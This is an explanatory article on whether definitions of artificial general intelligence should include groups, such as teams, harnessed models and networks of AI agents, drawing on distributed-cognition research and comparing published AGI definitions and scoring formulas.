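# Whether definitions of general intelligence should include collective or distributed cognition

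## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Researchers and companies disagree about how broad and how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. They also disagree, though less openly, about what kind of thing can count. The usual candidate is a single trained model, but models work through other software, companies now run many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) side by side, and people have always solved hard problems in teams. The dispute is over whether a definition of general intelligence should include such groups. Cognitive scientists and philosophers argued over a closely related question decades before it became relevant to AI companies.

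### The three parts of a definition

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Within days Jensen Huang went further and declared that AGI had arrived, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra.

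Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. This did not trouble Brockman, who allowed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Astra, the model before it or the model after it might be the one to cross most people's threshold. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters."

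"AGI has arrived" can be true or false only once the speaker has specified which abilities count, what standard performance has to meet, and what the unit of analysis is. The unit of analysis is the thing the speaker calls intelligent, such as a model, an agent, a team or a market.

Most of the public argument is about how broad a system's abilities must be and how high a standard they must meet, which vary independently. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, emphasizes breadth and thinks that AGI arrived with those early language models. He adds that many people who now talk about AGI mean artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability across virtually all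 domains. Marcus sets a much stricter standard. He and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and took success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. By his count, Astra manages one or two. Depending on the standard, AGI is either several years old or still to come, and further experiments on Astra would not settle which.

The unit of analysis gets far less attention. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides that definition into breadth and autonomy but does not discuss the word "systems", even though the results published around Astra's launch already depend on what counts as a system.

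One of them comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI agent enters a game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Any such test runs the model inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, its memory and the format of its inputs and outputs. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves its reasoning from one request to the next.

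Which of these scores is Astra's depends on whether the model is counted alone or together with its technical setup. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, counts the model alone. OpenAI had already rejected that separation when a similar change of setup raised the score of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 7.8% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the company argued that benchmarks never measure a model apart from the setup around it.

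The problem grows when a second model is involved. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI says a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then translated it into a formal language and verified it. The AGI Society warns that abilities shown across several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. That is surely right, but it leaves open whether the two models together could count as one system with the abilities of both.

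Huang's record is unclear in the same way. His September declaration was his second of the year, and he had cited the popularity of AI agents for the first, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Without a definition, we can't tell whether he meant the same kind of thing both times.

### A ship's navigation team

The best-known study of a group as a unit of analysis is Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), which draws on his research on ship navigation teams. In November 1980, Hutchins was aboard a US Navy vessel to study how the crew ran its steam plant. He spent his last hours aboard on the navigation bridge as the ship came down Puget Sound to Seattle, and he became interested in the navigation team's work. He began studying such teams at sea in 1984.

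Near land, a crew can find the ship's position by taking bearings. A bearing is the compass direction from the ship to a landmark, such as a lighthouse. If someone draws a line on the chart through the lighthouse in that direction, the ship must lie somewhere on the line. A bearing on a second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. A third bearing serves as a check.

A single sailor can do all this, but on the Navy bridge several people divided the work. Bearing takers sighted the landmarks and read their directions, and a plotter turned the readings into lines on the chart. An unsigned online summary, You On AI Field Guide's *Edwin Hutchins*, lists the parts of the system as bearing takers, plotters, charts, communication protocols and the physical layout of the bridge. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, also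 mentions the role of overlapping knowledge among team members. Once the team had a position, it started again because the ship had moved. Hutchins calls this loop the "fix cycle".

Hutchins began by studying the thinking of individuals, but after his first period of study at sea he began treating the whole team as the unit. A bearing taker can do the job without knowing where the ship is, and a plotter can do it without ever seeing the lighthouse, so a complete description of either person leaves out how the team finds the ship's position. Hutchins describes the process as information passing from medium to medium. The direction of a sight becomes a number, then a spoken report, then a pencil line. The same terms describe what happens inside and outside people's heads.

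He also had a more general reason, based on the division of labour. A workshop's output depends on its organisation as well as its workers. Hutchins argues that the same is true of thinking, and that a group has cognitive properties nobody could predict from those of its members. But he denies that groups always think better than individuals. In his computer simulations of communities of simple neural networks, more communication between the networks did not always help.

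The instruments matter as much as the people. Hutchins argues that a person working with a navigation tool forms a small system whose cognitive properties differ radically from those of the person alone. Other people did part of the computation long before the voyage, when they prepared the charts and tools.

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) later turned this practice into a principle in *Distributed cognition*. They argue that an investigator should draw the boundary around whatever elements work together in a cognitive process, wherever those elements are. They acknowledge that the boundary is sometimes the individual. In other cases, the process runs across the members of a group, between people and objects, or through time, so that earlier work changes what comes later. The navigation team's work is distributed in all three ways.

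### Performance, distribution and group minds

Someone who calls the navigation team intelligent could mean three different things, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from switching between them.

The most modest meaning is that the team performs well, getting the position right in time for the helmsman to use it. An observer can check this by comparing the team's fixes with the ship's true positions, without knowing how the team produced them. A group that achieves results its members could not achieve alone is usually said to have collective intelligence. Good performance by itself doesn't establish this, because a team might produce excellent fixes even if one gifted navigator did all the work.

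Distributed cognition is a different claim, that several people and instruments share the cognitive work. The evidence for it comes from observing who handles which piece of information, as Hutchins did. A group can distribute its cognition and still perform badly. If a bearing taker on a ship's navigation team keeps sighting the wrong lighthouse, the team still shares the work but plots the ship's position incorrectly.

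Distribution also doesn't show that the group itself thinks. Hollan and colleagues present distributed cognition as a perspective on all cognition, not a special kind of it. They apply it to single minds too, and cite Marvin Minsky's picture of the brain as a society of specialised agencies. If one person's cognition is also distributed, then finding distribution on the bridge can't by itself show whether the bridge has a mind.

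The most ambitious claim, called group-level cognition, is that a team has cognitive states of its own, in addition to those of its members. When the plotter marks the fix, the plotter believes that the ship is, say, two miles off the headland. Observing the bridge can't by itself settle whether the team also believes this. That also requires an account of what it takes to have a belief.

The claim that groups have a psychology is easy to confuse with a weaker one, which the paper *Group-Level Cognition* calls the social manifestation thesis. Roughly, the weaker claim is that individuals have some psychological abilities that show only when they belong to a suitable group. For example, a plotter who relies on other people's bearings needs a crew to exercise the skill, but the skill is still the plotter's. The paper criticizes contemporary work for confusing the two claims.

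Hutchins's wording does not always distinguish these claims. When he writes of the "cognitive properties" of a group, he could mean the speed and reliability of a process, or something closer to the group's own thoughts. His fieldwork supports the first reading well, because it traces how information moves and how the team's organisation affects the result. The second reading needs a philosophical argument, which observing the bridge cannot provide.

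A related idea, the extended mind, concerns one person plus tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include objects outside the body. In their example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory, and Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his memory. *Recognizing group cognition* (Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, 2010) treats group cognition as a special case of the same general claim, that systems larger than a human being, but containing one, are capable of cognition. Otto's case differs from the bridge, however, because Otto owns the belief stored in his notebook, while the bridge has several people and no obvious owner. A model with a harness looks more like Otto than like the navigation team.

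### Three positions on what should qualify

One view is that only single systems qualify as generally intelligent, so one model or agent, perhaps with its tools, must have the full range of abilities itself. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* assumes this in its everyday explanation of an AGI as a system that carries its knowledge from one domain to another, so that nobody needs a separate specialised system for each. People who take this view can credit the navigation team's intelligence to the people in it. Some will do so because they reject group-level cognition altogether, but one could also believe in group minds and still want the term AGI to refer to a single kind of machine.

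The opposite position is that any system that can perform the required tasks qualifies. It rests on a functional definition, which considers only what a system can do, not what it is made of or whether it has experiences. Hutchins's work gives this position some support. He found that one description of the underlying problem fits all known technical forms of human navigation, even though Micronesian navigators represent and solve it very differently from Western ones. If what matters is solving the problem, a lone sailor and a full bridge team can both count as navigators. By the same reasoning, a network of AI agents could count as AGI even if none of its members were generally intelligent alone, a possibility known as patchwork AGI. Supporters of this position don't have to prove that the network has a mind, but they do have to say where it ends. That is difficult because even a ship's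 crew depends on charts drawn by people outside it.

Others prefer separate terms for individuals and groups. They can accept everything the navigation team achieves and still not describe it with the word they use for a sailor, because the two descriptions support different predictions. A team's ability to fix a position is little evidence of what the plotter could do without the bearing takers. People who take this view must decide what counts as an individual and what counts as a group, which can be hard even when there is only one agent, as with a model that has an elaborate harness.

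The positions lead to different interpretations of the Navier–Stokes proof, if it survives independent scrutiny. If only single systems qualify, the proof is evidence about the internal model that generated it, and Astra gets credit for the formal version and the checking. If performance is enough, the two models may together count as the system that produced a verified proof, possibly along with the OpenAI staff who set them to work. If individual and collective abilities have separate terms, one would report what each model did and what the combination did, but use "AGI" only for the individual models.

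## How existing definitions of general intelligence treat groups

Few published definitions of AGI openly take any of these positions. Most describe in some detail the human performance a machine must match, then call the machine "a system", "an AI" or "an agent" without explaining what makes something one system. Whether a group could qualify often depends on how one interprets these terms, or on the rules of a test.

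The earliest uses of the term already had this gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg independently came up with the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which described AGI as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Both phrases suggest an individual, since a brain belongs to one creature and self-understanding seems to need a self, but neither rules out a group.

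### A formula that scores any policy

Legg and Marcus Hutter later proposed a much more abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places this definition among those closest to a consensus.

Legg and Hutter make their definition exact by describing an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses the number of heads in a toss of two coins and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

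The agent's intelligence is then its performance across all such environments, added up with more weight on the simple ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π (pi) is the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
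- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, 2 to the power −K(μ).
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The formula still gives narrow systems low scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, and chess has little weight. A crude learning program that keeps statistics on which actions brought rewards would score higher.

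Suppose that three people play the coin game together. One writes down every result, another uses the record to work out whether the coins are biased, and the third announces the guess. After any given history, the third person has some probability of announcing "none", "one" or "two". Those probabilities are a policy, so the formula applies to the trio exactly as it would to a single player, and it doesn't include their notes, discussion or division of labour.

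Legg and Hutter intended this freedom. Their definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", and they say the agent π could be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard or an algorithm that prints the digits of a square root. A ship's navigation team that receives sightings and reports positions would get a score the same way, as would a thousand AI agents behind one chat window. The formula even somewhat favors teams, because the environment waits for each action. A team can therefore confer for as long as it likes without losing reward, whereas a real ship keeps moving while its crew talks.

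Legg and Hutter's definition admits groups, but only because it admits anything with inputs and outputs. The formula doesn't specify the unit of analysis, so anyone using it must first decide where the inputs and outputs are. Suppose three people work together and one of them writes down the results in a notebook. One could score the trio, the trio without its notebook, or just the person who writes down the results, with the other two as part of the environment. Each score would be correct for the thing scored.

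### OpenAI's "systems" and the levels of AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This could mean that each system must outperform humans at most such work by itself, or that many systems could do so together, with one in law and another in logistics. "Humans" could also mean either individuals or organizations. No individual builds an airliner, so in much valuable work AI systems would be competing with companies. Only the word "autonomous" restricts what the systems can consist of. It counts against a group in which people make the important decisions, but not against a group of AI agents.

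OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 and *Our principles* in 2026. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the newer document is less about a future AGI and more about the present. It still refers to "other AGI efforts", however.

OpenAI also has a scale whose highest level sounds like a group. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five levels of progress, called chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. The fifth is AI that can do the work of an organization. This definition doesn't specify how many systems do the work, so a model that ran a company alone would reach level five, and so would ten thousand agents that ran it together.

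*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and concludes that a definition should concern capabilities, not processes. One of the nine is John Searle's "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Morris and colleagues thought it impractical because scientists have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious. The most obvious reason to exclude groups is doubt that they have minds, and that reason doesn't apply if the definition doesn't require a mind.

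Their own definition has several performance levels. A "Competent AGI" must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one must reach the 90th percentile. At the top level, a system "outperforms 100% of humans", as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

Morris and colleagues compare a system with a different group of skilled adults for each task. To be competent at writing English, a system has to match the median of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To be competent at translation or accounting, it has to match the median translator or accountant. Few people, if any, could do this for most cognitive tasks, so the standard is closer to the abilities of a well-staffed office than to those of one employee, although Morris and colleagues write of a single system.

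Morris and colleagues also include a group in their table of examples. They put Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, in the "General" column, though they class it as non-AI because people do the work. This is only one cell in a table, and they may not have been thinking about the unit of analysis when they filled it in. Still, they evidently thought a crowd could be general.

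### Comparing an AI with one person

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a single person as the standard, requiring an AGI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on ability tests. Each ability counts for up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

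*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, rates this approach highly for stating precisely which humans it uses as its reference. That precision covers only the human side of the comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they do not mean "a superhuman aggregate of all well-educated individuals' combined knowledge and skills". This limits what an AI has to match but leaves open what the AI can consist of, so it does not rule out a committee of narrow AIs that together match one well-educated adult.

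The testing rules leave less room for committees. For the commonsense questions, testers must disable external tools such as search. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover up a weakness, such as by searching for facts it can't reliably recall. They would probably take the same view of a model that passes its hard questions to another model. Yet they suggest that a future AI might gain long-term memory from an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. So they count memory inside the system as an ability but not help from outside, and they give no general rule for telling which parts are inside.

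Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, count much more as part of the system being tested. They also test ten abilities, and for each one they calculate what percentage of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the AI outperforms. But they recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, and they note that a modern AI system may be able to call other AI systems. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside, and the parts may not be separable. Even if the parts can be separated, testing the model alone would be a poor guide to how the system performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain has modules too.

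Burnell and colleagues acknowledge problems with treating the whole system as the unit. A model's intelligence then depends on its harness, which is like concluding that people become more intelligent when someone hands them a calculator. Tests can also stop measuring what they should. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the AI can go online. At the very least, Burnell and colleagues want the human participants to have the same tools as the AI. This works for a calculator, but if the AI can call other AI systems, the participants should presumably be able to call them too, and perhaps to consult colleagues. The AI would then no longer be compared with individuals.

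### Standards for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AGI as "roughly as intelligent as a single human", meaning median human performance on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The paper sets the bar this high "to avoid complications from precisely distinguishing between individuals and collectives". It also states that "a single ASI may consist of a collective of millions of instances", meaning copies of a model running in parallel.

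Genewein and colleagues illustrate the bar for ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, using only the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the technology because people could otherwise build an ASI and have it solve the problem. They also considered a definition on which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance, but rejected it, partly because it might set a much higher bar.

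If a system outperforms both the best individual and the best group, nobody needs to decide which of them is the right comparison. But this solution works only at the top of the scale. A collection of narrow systems, or patchwork AGI, might well match a median human without coming anywhere near a large research field. Whether it would count depends on whether it is "a system", which Genewein and colleagues don't specify.

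Copying makes it more awkward to treat collectives differently at the two ends of the scale. Genewein and colleagues list perfect copying among the advantages of digital intelligence and treat large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI. So a company might, in principle, produce an ASI by running millions of copies of an AGI and organizing them well, without improving any single copy. It would be odd to count that collective but not a smaller one that had just reached the human median.

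Nick Bostrom had already included groups in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes collective superintelligence as one of several forms. It consists of "a large number of smaller intellects" and vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom regarded companies and scientific communities as existing examples of collective intelligence, though far below that threshold. He thought collectives were best at problems that can be split into parts and worked on separately, and that a collective might eventually become a single mind if its members were integrated tightly enough. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bostrom for their definition of superintelligence but don't mention the collective form.

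Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* (2019) treats a group as the main candidate for general intelligence. Drexler imagined a growing collection of AI services, each for a limited task, including services that develop new services. When a new kind of task comes up, the collection can produce a service to handle it. He considered the collection general, though no single component has to be a general agent. Bostrom had listed groups alongside individuals, whereas Drexler offered the group as an alternative to building a general individual.

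A definition of intelligence doesn't have to start from individuals. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes a 2023 account by Attard-Frost in which agents, their environments and the people who measure them "collectively" construct intelligent performance. Attard-Frost was not defining AGI, however, so the account doesn't specify which groups would qualify.

| Definition | Decisive words | Treatment of groups |
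|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | "no limits on the internal workings of the agent" | Admits any group with one set of inputs and outputs |
| OpenAI, Charter | "highly autonomous systems" | Silent on groups of AIs; counts against groups that depend on people |
| OpenAI, five levels | "organizations" | Silent on whether one AI or many do the work |
| Morris and colleagues | "capabilities, not processes" | Silent in the definition; lists a human crowd as general but not AI |
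| Hendrycks and colleagues | "a well-educated adult" | Silent in the definition; test rules count against outside help |
| Burnell and colleagues | "the system as a whole" | Admits other AIs if they are built into the system |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | "a single human" | Silent |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | "a collective of millions of instances" | Admits groups |
| Bostrom, collective superintelligence | "a large number of smaller intellects" | Requires a group |
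| Drexler, AI services | "Comprehensive AI Services" | Makes a group the main candidate |

None of these definitions explicitly excludes groups. This does not establish a broad consensus, partly because many of the definitions do not mention groups and partly because the same people wrote several of them. Legg wrote or co-wrote four of the works in the table.

### Three specialists and a router

Even if a definition requires an AGI to be good at everything and combines the scores strictly, a group of narrow systems can still qualify, as a small example shows.

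Three AI specialists, one each for law, chemistry and music, might each score 0.9 in their own domain and 0.1 in the other two. The arithmetic mean of each specialist's scores would be (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37. The geometric mean would be the cube root of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.21. A mediocre generalist that scores 0.37 in all three domains would have the same arithmetic mean as a specialist but a higher geometric mean, also 0.37.

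Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues on these grounds. Adding up ten scores lets excellent mathematics make up for a complete lack of long-term memory. Fourati instead uses a whole family of means, in which s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

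With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which for our specialist is about 0.14. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's final measure averages AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. For the specialist, this is about 0.22. GPT-5 drops from 58% (Hendrycks and colleagues report 57%) to 24%, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%.

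A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on the number chosen. The general argument is more persuasive than the exact figures. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability limits the others. It therefore makes sense to penalize an uneven profile when measuring how generally capable an individual is.

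If the team adds a router, a program that reads each task and sends it to the right specialist, and the router never makes a mistake, the team scores 0.9 in all three domains. Any average of equal numbers is that same number, so the team scores 0.9 for every value of p and on Fourati's final measure. A single model with the same three scores would get the same result, so a rule based only on the scores can't admit one and exclude the other.

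The measure Fourati calls "coherence-based" detects whether a system's abilities are equally strong, not whether they work together. In an individual, equally strong abilities may well work together, which is why the choice of mean matters there. In the team they do not, since the law specialist never uses the chemistry specialist's knowledge. Fourati also estimates the effect of fixing GPT-5's worst weakness by raising its score for long-term memory storage from 0% to 30% and leaving the other nine scores unchanged. Attaching a separate memory system that scored 30% would change the numbers in the same way.

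The geometric mean, the stricter of the two, was supposed to penalize specialists, but combining them can raise it even when the router is bad. Suppose that the scores are success rates and the router picks a specialist at random. The team then succeeds about 37% of the time in every domain. Its arithmetic mean is no better than that of a single specialist, but its geometric mean rises from 0.21 to 0.37 because its success rate doesn't vary by domain.

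Harder tasks would better expose the team's limits. A patent dispute over a new drug requires law and chemistry at once, and a router that can choose only one specialist will probably fail at it. Burnell and colleagues test problem solving and social cognition partly because these require several abilities together, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that many of their tests do too. With enough such tasks, the routed team would lose its high score, but a team whose specialists could exchange their work might still pass. To exclude a team that passes everything, a definition has to specify what counts as one system.

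## The argument for counting groups

Some researchers see no need to exclude a team that passes everything. The reasoning behind their view has four steps:

1. Whether something is intelligent depends on what it does.
2. Some groups solve novel problems across many domains.
3. A definition that considers only what a system does doesn't limit intelligence to a single mind.
4. So a group of AI agents that performs well enough is generally intelligent.

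The conclusion follows from steps 1 and 3 alone. If only performance matters, and any number of minds may produce it, then a group that performs well enough qualifies even if no such group has ever existed. Step 2 gives a reason to take the possibility seriously. Without it, such a group might seem so far-fetched that nobody would write a definition with it in mind.

### Two forecasts and a critique

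In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the argument to forecast how AGI might arrive. They define AGI as a general-purpose AI system "capable of performing any task that humans can routinely perform". Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that it may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is AGI alone. Their main concern is safety. Most safety methods, such as training a model on human feedback, deal with one model at a time, and developers who test each agent separately could miss an ability that only the network has.

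In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) similarly forecast that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. They compare this with earlier transitions in the history of life that they describe as highly social, from the first multicellular organisms to human culture. According to Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, they also point out that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", since it is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. They place the intelligence of a network in the rules and feedback mechanisms that connect the agents, rather than in any one of them.

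Agüera y Arcas also thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. The two views are compatible only if future AGI has to meet a higher standard than those models met.

Neither forecast discusses at length whether a group *should* count. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, come closer to that question because they object to treating the definition of AGI as a technical matter. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, which both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Anyone who defines AGI therefore decides which abilities are worth having, often without admitting it. They also want AI researchers to take the social character of intelligence seriously, in people as well as machines.

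Disability advocates have objected that standard intelligence tests ignore how disabled people can perform within a broader social context. For example, a deaf lawyer who works with an interpreter may be excellent at the job but do badly on a spoken test taken without the interpreter. Testing people alone is a choice, and it favors some people over others. But it doesn't follow that the lawyer and the interpreter share one intelligence. One could equally conclude that the lawyer should have an interpreter during the test, and that the score would still be the lawyer's.

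### How a patchwork would work

A patchwork needs agents with different strengths and some way for them to find and use one another. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work and asks Agent B, which can search, for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyze trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. In the example, none of the four agents can produce the financial analysis alone.

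Many single agents can now search, read filings and run code, so nobody needs four of them for this report. The example still shows where the extra ability comes from. Each agent receives material it couldn't have obtained by itself, though none gets better at its own job. In the same way, the plotter on a ship's bridge can fix a position without seeing the lighthouse.

A network that can only write financial reports is not general, however. To make it general, Agent A would have to do the same with a legal dispute, a piece of music or a kind of task it had never seen. It would have to work out how to divide each task, which agents to ask and whether their answers were any good. An agent that could do this for most cognitive tasks would be much of the way to being an AGI by itself. Tomašev and colleagues expect that a smarter coordinator could turn a network into an AGI quite suddenly. But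 they also think a patchwork might not need a central coordinator, because agents could borrow skills from one another directly or buy them in a market. In that case, the generality would belong to the network, though it is much harder to see how such a network would handle a task that no agent recognized as its own.

The agents don't need to be different models. Many may be copies of one model with different harnesses. A harness can build in knowledge of a domain and guide the model through the steps the domain requires, which often makes the agent worse at other things. Two copies of a model can therefore become a document reader and a programmer. Copies might also work together more easily than people do, because they can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can in principle deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers. Shared standards such as the Model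 Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol are already making agents easier to connect by letting them discover tools and pass work to each other.

The economic part of the hypothesis explains why anyone would build so many specialists. The most capable models are expensive, and for most tasks a cheaper one is good enough. Suppose an insurer can check a claim with a top model for $1 or with a specialized model for 5 cents, and the top model makes one mistake in every 100 claims while the specialist makes three. The top model then costs an extra $95 per 100 claims to avoid two mistakes, so it is worth using only if a mistake costs the insurer more than $47.50. Tomašev and colleagues expect decisions like this to produce a huge variety of specialized agents, with routers to send each task to a suitable one. Even if top models became much cheaper, specialists might still be slightly cheaper.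 AGI would then be a mature economy of agents, which is a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

This convincingly explains specialization, but not why general ability would appear in a network first. The insurer's top model might already be able to do everything, in which case AGI exists and is just too expensive for routine claims. The specialists also might not cover most cognitive tasks between them, since companies build agents for work that somebody will pay for.

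So the forecast depends on a separate claim, that single models have gaps other agents can fill. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no individual model had come close to having all the necessary abilities, and that a model could reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then fail at an easy one. Nine months later, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he believed his company had reached AGI. If he was right by some reasonable standard, a single model met that standard before any patchwork did. That would refute the forecast, but a patchwork that arrived later could still count as AGI.

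### Is performance all that matters?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Morris and colleagues defined AGI by capabilities for a practical reason, and would reconsider if researchers learned to measure a system's internal processes too. They also stress that the choice of definition affects which research gets funded. One researcher told a journalist that he knew of no grant offered in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI. Some scientists think that imitating human cognition would produce more useful AI, so the practical case for ignoring processes is also open to dispute.

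Defining intelligence by performance because it is convenient weakens the argument for counting groups but doesn't defeat it. People who do so can claim that a network of agents meets their definition, but not that they have discovered that the network is intelligent in some deeper sense. The argument's conclusion requires only the first claim, provided that nobody reads more into it. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires a mind will reject the argument's first step, and nothing in the later steps should change that person's view.

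The third step, that a performance-based definition doesn't limit intelligence to one mind, is true of definitions that consider only performance, such as Legg and Hutter's. It isn't true of every definition that uses tests. For Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, it also matters who or what supplies the answer.

The argument applies only to groups that can accept a task and return a result without someone outside the group organizing the work. A mere collection doesn't meet this condition. The apps in a phone's app store can translate, play chess, identify birds and fill in tax returns, but nobody calls the store generally intelligent. Its performance is enough to explain why, without any reference to minds. The store can't complete a tax return by itself, because the customer has to choose the app, open it and type in the numbers.

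### Groups of people and groups of agents

People who argue that groups can be generally capable often cite examples from history. The Roman Empire governed tens of millions of people on three continents. The English East India Company, a trading firm founded in 1600, eventually ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Its directors in London waited months for letters from India, and none of them could have understood everything the company was doing. Markets have no directors, but the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge scattered among huge numbers of people, which no central planner could collect.

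Rome and the East India Company are better examples than a market. Both raised taxes, fought wars, kept accounts and settled lawsuits, which is a wide range of abilities. A market sets prices and allocates goods. It may do this very well, but its narrow range makes it look more like the chess computer Deep Blue than like a general intelligence.

The East India Company also shows how much a judgment of performance depends on whose goals are considered. It served its shareholders well for long periods, while Bengal suffered a terrible famine under its rule in 1770. A shareholder and a Bengali farmer would have disagreed about whether it governed well, as we should expect if Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that intelligence is partly an evaluative concept.

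A more serious problem is that all these groups consisted of people. An East India Company clerk could learn a new language, notice that an order from London made no sense, and improvise when a ship sank. Whenever the company met something unexpected, a generally intelligent person was there to deal with it. History therefore shows that generally intelligent people can achieve much more when they are well organized, but not that narrow agents can become general by organizing themselves.

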